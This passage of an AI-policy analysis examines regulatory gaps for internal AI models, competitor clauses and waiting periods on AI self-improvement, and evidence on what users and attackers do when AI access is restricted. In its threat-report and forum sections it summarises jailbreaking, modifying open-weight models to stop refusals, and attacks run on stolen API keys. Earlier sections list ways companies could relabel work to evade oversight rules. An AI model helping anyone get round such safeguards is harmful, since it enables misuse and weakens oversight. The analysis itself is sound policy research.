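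A company can change an internal model every day, without the version numbers that customers expect. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains, connects to new tools and builds into its workflow throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU's Code is better in principle because it requires an update when capabilities change materially, and it gives new tools and more computing power as examples, but the provider still decides what is material.

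To tell whether a law applies, a regulator needs to know how much computing a company used in training, or what a model can do, but it often cannot demand this information until it has established that the law applies. Customers, researchers and competitors supply some of the evidence about a public product, while the regulator depends on the company, an employee or an accident to reveal information about an internal model.

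This analysis is based on the wording of the laws. It does not show that any company has used these gaps to avoid a duty, and the lack of information would make such a case hard to find.

### Whether EU law reaches unreleased models

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal site Lawfare in September 2026, Andrš argued that companies cannot assume the EU Act doesn't cover an unreleased model. The question had become practical in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

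The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software that lets people use it. The rules on systems apply when a company puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include supply "for own use". The rules on general-purpose models refer only to placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models in operational use, because staff normally reach a model through tools and company software.

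The Commission's guidelines partly support this reading. Bird & Bird's list of examples includes models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot arguably meets the first condition, but one that a few researchers use to explore ideas may not.

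The Act also excludes research and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, and systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think neither exclusion should cover a model that helps build the next commercial model, because that work is product development. If courts agreed, a company could not avoid the Act just by calling it research.

Other lawyers read the Act more narrowly. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* explains that a company places a model on the market when it makes the model available to others in the EU, so use by its own staff alone does not count. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes that internal models are "not obviously" covered by the Act, whereas SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. Apollo offers four possible readings under which the Act would cover them. One applies to systems that a developer makes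 available for its own use in the EU, so an American company might try to avoid it by keeping an unreleased model away from its European offices.

The case that the EU AI Act covers internal models looks fairly strong when staff in the EU use a model to build a product that the company sells there, and much weaker when all the use takes place elsewhere. It also relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but does not itself create a duty. If an internal model does count as being on the market, the duty to write a detailed report would seem to follow, but Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive only the general description. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

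### SB 53 after its first year

Californian law explicitly covers internal use, so the main uncertainty there is how well the duties work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they have most of the expertise. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The law is meant to produce evidence that later rules can build on, and it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

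More than a year after the law passed, California still had to make important choices about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports, according to Singer and colleagues. They also say that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and has yet to deal with AI that fully automates AI research. That last problem would arise largely inside the companies, where the law provides the least information.

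Kwon and Casper point out that the law calls for summaries without the underlying test data, and they find no independent mechanism to confirm that a summary is accurate. The quarterly reports may still help, because a company has to assess its internal risks to describe them, and a false description creates a record that a later investigation can use. But an official cannot tell from a reassuring summary whether internal use is safe or the company has looked at only part of it.

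Companies can also keep the documents they write for the law separate from the ones that guide their decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The two documents need not conflict, and a company may have good reasons to separate legal duties from voluntary ones. But a regulator who reads only the legal document may miss commitments or exceptions that matter in practice.

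Federal action could change what states can collect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that became public in October 2026. The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. The Trump administration also has a framework for approving models, but it had not published the framework by mid-October, and it was unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

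### Clauses that loosen a limit when rivals do not follow

Unlike a law that covers the whole industry, a company's own policy doesn't bind its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by making some of their limits depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model with dangerous capabilities must have before release. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI reduce these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

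Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for such clauses is that a limit on one company may only move the risk elsewhere. If a rival offers an equally capable model that answers everything, the leakage rate among people determined to cause harm may be close to 1. A pause can also fail if a less careful developer reaches the same capability a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

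ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese rivals would gain less from an American slowdown than many people assume. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. They learn by distillation and by copying proven methods, among other ways. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. The revenue American companies gave up would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

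These are estimates, since no such slowdown has taken place. They are also of little use for judging competition between two American companies, which may be much closer to each other than to any Chinese rival. A long delay might also erase a lead that would survive a short one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

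The main objection to competitor clauses is that each company can cite the other. If two companies are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to pause under a condition like Anthropic's, even if each would have paused had the other paused. OpenAI's clause avoids the simplest form of this problem, because two companies cannot each have stronger safeguards than the other. But it would still let OpenAI lower its requirements towards those of the least careful developer with a comparable model, and an open-weight release could make that change permanent.

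Some safeguards can also still be useful when a rival's model is unsafe, since casual users may give up rather than switch. In a hypothetical case, 100 people seek help with an attack, and 30 of them would move to the rival's model if OpenAI refused. If OpenAI drops its safeguard because the rival has none, it helps the other 70 as well. The added risk depends on how much harm those 70 could do, so it is important that OpenAI is required to assess overall risk, though it makes that assessment itself.

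Tech Trenches makes a related complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It says the company would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would refuse. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to slow down. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's stock-market filing had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The clauses permit a company to loosen its limits but do not require it to.

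### Waiting periods before a new model helps to build the next

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a possible American law based on five principles. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

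Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and may extend it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. The wait begins when training ends. *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA para desarrollar sus próximos modelos* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, adds that staff can use the model during those two weeks for safety testing and alignment (work on whether the model behaves as intended) once Anthropic considers it safe for internal use. Amodei's proposed law would also have narrow exceptions for safety work.

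Unlike a condition on release, a waiting period applies even if the company never sells the model, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping the model in-house. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, model the rule's effect on AI progress. They find that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to later models. They are still modest because research can continue with older models, the best of which is only slightly behind the new one.

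Lifland's estimates are similar. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He expects a 14-day wait to delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

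That last assumption matters because the proposed law would cover only models with *significantly* greater capabilities. A company could release five small updates instead of one large one and argue that none was significant. It could also declare training finished early to start the waiting period, then describe the remaining work as fine adjustment. An agency could close both loopholes by comparing each version, whatever the company calls it, with the last model that completed the wait, so that small gains are counted together.

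Relabelling the purpose of the work is harder to prevent. A team that uses a new model to find faults in the company's training software can call this security work, but the repaired software may also train the next model faster. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capability work during its 14-day wait. The essay says an evaluator could judge where the line falls but, according to the blog, does not commit anyone to check the wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record.

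A log of those jobs would be a reasonable minimum. It could record which team ran each job, how much computing it used and what happened to the result. An evaluator inside the company could compare a sample of jobs with their labels and look for supposed safety projects whose results went straight into the next training run. Some jobs would serve both purposes, and a log would not be enough to classify them. A rule could cap the total computing used for exempt work during the wait. This would limit the damage from overly generous labels, but it would also hold back real safety research.

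### Other ways to count internal use

A disclosure duty can reveal internal use without delaying it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a proposal from April 2025, would have developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise or grow through AI-accelerated research. The duty depends on the danger, so calling the work a test would not remove it. A company could still avoid reporting by judging that the danger was not catastrophic, or that AI had contributed little to it.

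Amodei's principles also include a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The start of training seems easier to verify, because a large run occupies many chips for a long time. Internal use can begin gradually, as a few engineers try the model and then come to depend on it. A company could delay the assessment for months by calling this period a trial. Amodei would also let the government block internal training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects contested decisions, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

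Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does. A duty could apply once a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The project's name would then matter less. Inspectors can check records of access permissions, but reliance is harder to establish. If engineers say they could do without the model, an official would need to know a good deal about their work to disagree.

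They also consider a threshold based on the total computing power that a model has used to answer requests. A company could not avoid this threshold by relabelling research as safety testing, because both count. For the same reason, a week of harmless document summaries would count the same as a week of work on a more dangerous model. Lifland instead favours a cap on the computing power that goes into AI research. That is closer to the activity he wants to slow, but it again depends on the purpose of the computing, and a company could record research as customer service or safety work.

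| Proposal | How a company might relabel its use | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | As safety work, or as a minor update | A log of jobs; comparison with the last model that completed the wait |
| Report of catastrophic risks | As a risk below the threshold | Independent tests; employees |
| Risk assessment before internal use | As a trial | Records of who used the model and when |
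| Duties based on function | As work that does not rely on the model | Access permissions; interviews with staff |
| Threshold on all computing for requests | As another company's use | Records of chips and their owners |
| Cap on computing for AI research | As customer service or safety work | Comparison of jobs with accounts of their purpose |

All these proposals need penalties, which can be applied only if someone notices the breach. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only reliable source of information about breaches. The protections they describe in SB 53 cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group could report capability research labelled as safety work and have no protection under those provisions.

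## Natural experiments: what users did when access was cut off

In spring 2023 people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, and in June 2026 customers everywhere lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Both events were natural experiments. In a natural experiment, an outside decision changes what some people can use, and researchers compare those people with others whose access stayed the same. Nearly everyone in the data was doing ordinary work, mostly writing software, so the studies are better evidence of how easily people find a substitute than of what happens to misuse when access is cut off.

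### Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and far fewer people relied on AI at work than do today.

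Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. There were 1,786 users in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. The study measured the change from the Monday and Tuesday before Italy's ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it, and compared Italy with the other two countries. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release (a packaged version of a program, ready for others to install) on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. There was no significant difference over the next three working days.

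The 50% figure is based on few events. The sample had about 960 such users in Italy, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points over two days means about 23 fewer occasions when a user published a release. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a fall of about 90%. There was no significant effect on total GitHub activity, the number of code changes or a broader index of output, nor on any measure for users who listed no organisation.

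Kreitmeir and Raschky thought output recovered because people found ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative index. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

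None of these figures measures how many people got back into ChatGPT, since both tools have many other uses and someone who already had a VPN had no need to search for one. People who returned through a VPN evaded the Italian authority's block but not OpenAI's own safety limits, because their requests still reached OpenAI's servers, where the company could read them and apply its usual safeguards.

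A year later, the same economists replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. For the first two working days after the ban, less experienced developers in Italy were about 10% more likely to do any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Experienced developers showed no overall change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT made many mistakes in 2023 and that less experienced developers lost time finding and correcting them. In the later paper, they also call the evidence of workarounds tentative.

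Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found almost the opposite for beginners. Their data cover 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. Productivity, measured as the number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban and by 8.7% in the first week. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, but did not change significantly among more established users.

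| Study | GitHub users | Time covered after the ban began | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | About a week | Half as many releases for two working days, among users with an organisation; other measures flat |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days | Beginners more active; experienced users little changed |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Eight weeks, including four after the ban ended | Productivity down 6.4% during the ban, and 15.2% among beginners |

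Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see the effects of losing an AI tool, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for the first week also shows a fall. The difference in what the studies counted may matter more. The 2024 paper recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, and the 2025 paper counted how much they did, so a beginner could have been active on more days and still produced less.

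The papers also disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. According to the 2024 paper, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard had launched a few weeks earlier and were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in Europe yet, and that Bard launched there in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Those dates make their account more likely for ordinary users, though someone with a VPN might have reached either service.

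GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues reasoned that if developers had switched to it, the ban would have reduced productivity less in the programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects that used only those languages and by 8.5% in projects that used only unsupported ones. They call the two results similar and conclude that there was no substantial switching. But the drop was smaller in the supported languages, as it would be if developers had switched, and the difference is well within the margin of error, so the test could easily have missed a moderate shift.

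Their check for VPN use is less convincing. They looked at the first week separately, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN by then, but searches for VPNs surged that week. Their weekly estimates also don't show a steady recovery. Productivity was down about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth, and only the first and fourth falls were statistically significant.

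None of the three papers establishes a leakage rate, because output is not the same as AI use. The 6.4% fall could mean that ChatGPT had raised output by about that much and every Italian developer lost access. It could also mean that ChatGPT had raised output by twice as much and half of its users regained access or found an equally good substitute.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The second case involved far more capable AI and many more substitutes. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Amazon researchers then used the model to obtain information on carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a more powerful model, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, and left its other models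 running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order came as an unpublished letter, according to the National Law Review. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) called it the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model, rather than against chips or model weights. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it covered some internal use, but as Anthropic described it, American employees could still use the models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

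Many people concluded that the suspension had driven developers to Chinese models. The figures behind this conclusion come from *Quantitative Analysis*, an unsigned online post that used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. The table gives the post's weekly figures, except for the Anthropic volumes for the first and third weeks and the combined share in the last row, which are calculated from them.

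| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic (trillion tokens) | 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.7 | 5.63 |
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Share listed for GLM | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers together, including GLM's | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6% in two weeks. Over the same period GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from nothing to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. However, about half of Anthropic's fall reversed the gain that came with the launch of Fable 5. Its share ended 1.5 points lower than in the week before the launch, while its traffic was about a trillion tokens a week higher. The launch week is also a poor baseline, because Fable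 5 was available for only about half of it.

The Chinese developers' combined share hardly moved, and in late June it was slightly lower than before the suspension. GLM-5.2 seems to have taken users largely from other Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, whose share fell from 24.5% to 22.1%. Some former Fable 5 users may still have moved to GLM while other people left Chinese models for American ones. Weekly totals can't rule this out, because they don't track individual users.

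GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted users in any case. Z.ai announced it on 16 June, four days after the suspension, and published the weights the following day. It cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, and two popular coding tools added it on the day of release. The daily figures suggest that its arrival mattered more than the loss of Fable 5. In the first three days after the suspension, traffic to Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average of 63 billion. It jumped to 231 billion only on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. This evidence is not conclusive, because two of the first three days fell on a weekend and people need time to choose a replacement.

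Use of Chinese models also began growing before the suspension and continued to grow after it. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) shows that by April Chinese developers of open-weight models had more than half of the traffic among OpenRouter's largest vendors. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts GLM-5.2 at about 570 billion tokens a day, compared with roughly 300 billion in late June, although the two sources may not count tokens in the same way. Sacra also reports that the volume of Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August, which it attributes to developers using cheaper models for easier tasks.

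The table in *Quantitative Analysis* also conflicts with the post's own daily figures, because it gives GLM a share of zero in early June, when those figures show GLM-5.1 in use. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM-5.1 would have had about 1.8% of the traffic in the first week and about 1.3% in the second. With both GLM models included, GLM's share rose by about six points. The shares of the eight vendors in the table add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks but only 95% in the last, so the early and late shares may not be percentages of the same total.

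The leakage rate calculated from these numbers depends heavily on what would have happened without the suspension. GLM-5.2 gained about 2.1 trillion tokens a week, and Anthropic's traffic fell by 0.32 trillion. If the suspension caused both changes, the leakage rate would be almost 700%. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7% share of a growing market, its loss would be about 1 trillion tokens and the rate would be just over 200%. If GLM-5.2 would have grown just as fast without the suspension, its growth would add nothing to the rate. None of these calculations includes people who downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own hardware, because their requests don't pass through OpenRouter.

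### Following the same developers through the suspension

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) offers a stronger analysis because it follows individual people, 297 developers who used Fable 5 during the three days before the suspension. It uses data from GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line to its work that names the model, so Hua could see which Claude model had helped with each proposal.

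While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these developers' Claude-credited pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. The users who stayed with Claude mostly switched to Anthropic's next best model, which was already in the same tool and on the same account, so switching took very little effort. Anthropic could also still see their requests.

When Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% of the Claude-credited pull requests named it. This is not good evidence that users had left permanently. Another third of the requests credited Claude without naming a model, mostly because of one developer's custom settings, and excluding those requests raises the figure to about 41%. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic had released another new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

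These percentages count only work that credits Claude, so they leave out any work that developers moved to another company's tool. Hua therefore also collected every pull request the developers opened, whether or not it mentioned AI. The share crediting Claude was 16.5% in the three days after the launch and 6.7% during the suspension. Developers opened about as many pull requests as before the launch (5.0 a day, compared with 4.8).

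The leakage rate would be about 100% if all the missing Claude work had moved to rival AI tools, and zero if developers had finished trying out a new model or had stopped crediting it. Zero seems closer, because the share of pull requests crediting Claude after the suspension, 6.7%, was the same as before Fable 5 came out. The suspension ended a brief surge in the use of Claude, and there is no sign that it pushed use below the earlier level. But more than nine in ten pull requests didn't credit Claude, and there is no way to tell which of them a rival's model helped to write.

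Hua mainly asked whether losing the better model made the developers less productive. The study compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. Projects had already accepted more than 90% before the launch, which left little room for improvement. Acceptance is also a weak test of quality, because in a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% of those merged were approved by the person who wrote them.

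Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tools tasks that the older model could already do. Having access to Fable 5 also did not always mean using it. On one coding benchmark, about one in five Fable 5 runs switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal.

As in the earlier example of the bird flu researcher, moving users to a weaker model can reduce harm without driving them away, but only to the extent that the weaker model is worse at the harmful task. Anthropic disputed that Opus 4.8 was worse in the case that led to the order, arguing that any sufficiently capable model, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software weakness and write code to exploit it. If so, moving users to Opus 4.8 did nothing about that danger, although Fable 5 might still have been more useful for harder attacks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but outsiders could test its claim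 by giving both models the same task.

Hua's sample is small and unusual, made up of people who adopted a new model within three days and worked in public. Only about 1% of accepted pull requests written with Claude Code's help name the model in their description. The suspension also lasted less than three weeks, and Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. A company that expected to lose every Claude model permanently would have much more reason to pay to switch providers or install its own model.

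### Communities and models that moved to other sites

Older evidence on permanent bans comes from social media. Reddit closed its forum r/Incels in 2017, and restricted r/The_Donald in 2020 before closing it too. Both communities continued on their own websites. In 2021 Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared what members posted before and after the moves. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving, but some signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among users from r/The_Donald.

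In the terms used for AI limits, leakage was well above zero but below 100%, and the average post may have become more harmful after the move. If half of the posts survived a move, the average post would have to become twice as harmful to cancel the benefit of having fewer posts. The study does not provide a figure for harm per post, because it measured toxic language rather than harm. The people who stay after a move are also likely to be the most committed, so the average post could become more toxic even if nobody's behaviour changed.

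Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, offers a case closer to open-weight AI. In May 2025, it banned models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. Many of these were small add-on files that adapt a general image model to one person's face, and some users used them to make sexual images without that person's consent. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of Civitai's models of real people on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them.

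That number shows that the ban did not remove the models from the internet, but it isn't a leakage rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many people downloaded the copies and how many would have downloaded the originals if Civitai had kept them. Some casual users probably never looked for the new location, while anyone who had saved a file before the ban could keep using it without visiting either site.

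A forum loses much of its value when only some of its members move, because people go there to talk to one another. An AI model file works just as well after a move, even if only one person has kept a copy. Bans on sharing a model are therefore probably easier to get around than bans on a community, at least for people who know what they are looking for. Hugging Face can still limit sharing by deleting what people upload.

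### When employers restrict AI

An employer's ban on AI tools creates a similar situation on a small scale, since staff can switch to a personal account or their own phone. The Gartner survey described earlier suggests that this is common, but the respondents were managers, who may overestimate how often it happens or miss most of it.

The first Italian study offers weak evidence that workplaces can make a block more effective. Releases fell only among developers who listed an organisation, and only on working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people who worked from home at the weekend might already have had a VPN or found it easier to set one up. The same reasoning could explain why developers without an organisation showed no effect, but there were so few releases that this result could also be due to chance.

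A company could measure its own leakage rate more directly by restricting AI use in some departments a few months before others. It could then compare the fall in use on company accounts with anonymous reports of use on personal ones. Employees would have a reason to under-report, so the result would probably be too low. The company could partly correct for this by counting connections to AI services on its network, but it would miss anyone who used a phone on mobile data.

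## Threat reports and forum data: where misuse moves

The programmers in the GitHub studies were mostly doing ordinary work. People who use AI for crime or espionage leave traces elsewhere, in the records of AI companies, on criminal forums, on their own computers and in the networks they attack. Some switch to models that nobody monitors, but many stay with commercial models, sometimes even after a ban.

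### Accounts that Anthropic banned

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

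If the accounts divided about evenly between the two periods, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, but the accounts are not a random sample. The study includes only the banned accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify, and the company banned many more. If its investigators got better at documenting serious attacks, more of those attacks would enter the sample even if attackers behaved as before. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

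Guru and colleagues also found that users' requests changed. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. They interpret this as a shift towards riskier work, but it is also consistent with some users moving to other models. People who wanted only a phishing email had less reason to stay, because an older open-weight model may be good enough for that.

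Such departures alone could raise the high-risk share. Suppose Anthropic had banned 400 accounts in the first period, 134 of them medium risk or higher. If the second period also had 134 such accounts, but the low-risk ones had fallen from 266 to 105, the high-risk share would have reached 56% without any increase in dangerous users. Guru and colleagues believe the number of attackers using AI is growing, which would make a departure on that scale unlikely, but a smaller one could still explain part of the change.

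If the most dangerous users stopped using Claude, the number of bans would barely fall. Of the 832 banned users, only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

### After a refusal or a ban

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers seven kinds of harm from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show what kinds of misuse can happen but not how often misuse happens.

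The chikungunya platform described earlier sent refused requests to a competitor's model, but its developers also kept returning to Claude. Within weeks of the ban, they were working on the platform under new identities through ordinary consumer subscriptions, which Anthropic monitors. Their customers, meanwhile, continued to reach Claude through partner services with zero data retention.

In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform. Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write batches of 50 tweets that posed as spontaneous political comment in Kenya. Anthropic's account of the case doesn't establish whether this person turned to Claude after losing access to OpenAI's models or had used both all along. Without the tip, each company would have known about only part of the activity.

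Someone misusing a monitored model can also stay on it under another customer's name. An API key, a kind of password, identifies the customer who pays for a program's requests. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The requests still reach the provider, so this isn't leakage, but they arrive mixed with the key owner's legitimate traffic, and the provider may at first suspect or ban the wrong customer.

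Some people don't know which model they are using. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. If surveyed, those customers would have said they used Claude.

In the cases it reported, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. It credits the models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber work. However, Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months, and the general public has no access to Mythos 5, so attackers may simply have had little chance to misuse them.

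### Talk on criminal forums

Forum posts can show interest in models that no provider monitors. Bitsight, a security company, tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some modify the models to stop them from refusing.

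Discussion of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, also grew, by about three quarters, and was still the biggest topic. AI discussion as a whole rose by 45%, so jailbreaking's share of it increased by about a fifth. If most members had moved to models without refusals, they would have had less reason to discuss jailbreaking.

Some posts about jailbreaking concern open-weight models, though. CBS News describes how Mindgard, an AI security company, spent a week jailbreaking the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 and obtained instructions for making weapons. Some forum members may also find it easier to jailbreak an open-weight model with prompts than to modify its weights.

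Other posts suggest that commercial models are still in demand. One seller offered an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the owners of the keys pay for the attacks. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight could not verify this. Another seller offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, about a twentieth of the official price. The seller may be able to read the requests, as with other hosted open-weight models, and the police could later seize any records the seller keeps.

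Bitsight's counts of mentions don't measure use. Ransomware mentions fell by 49% over the same months, but police takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the fall, so it doesn't show that attacks halved. Criminal use of GLM, likewise, may not have risen as fast as mentions of it. A mention might be an advertisement, a question or a complaint, and people with a reliable private setup may have no reason to post at all.

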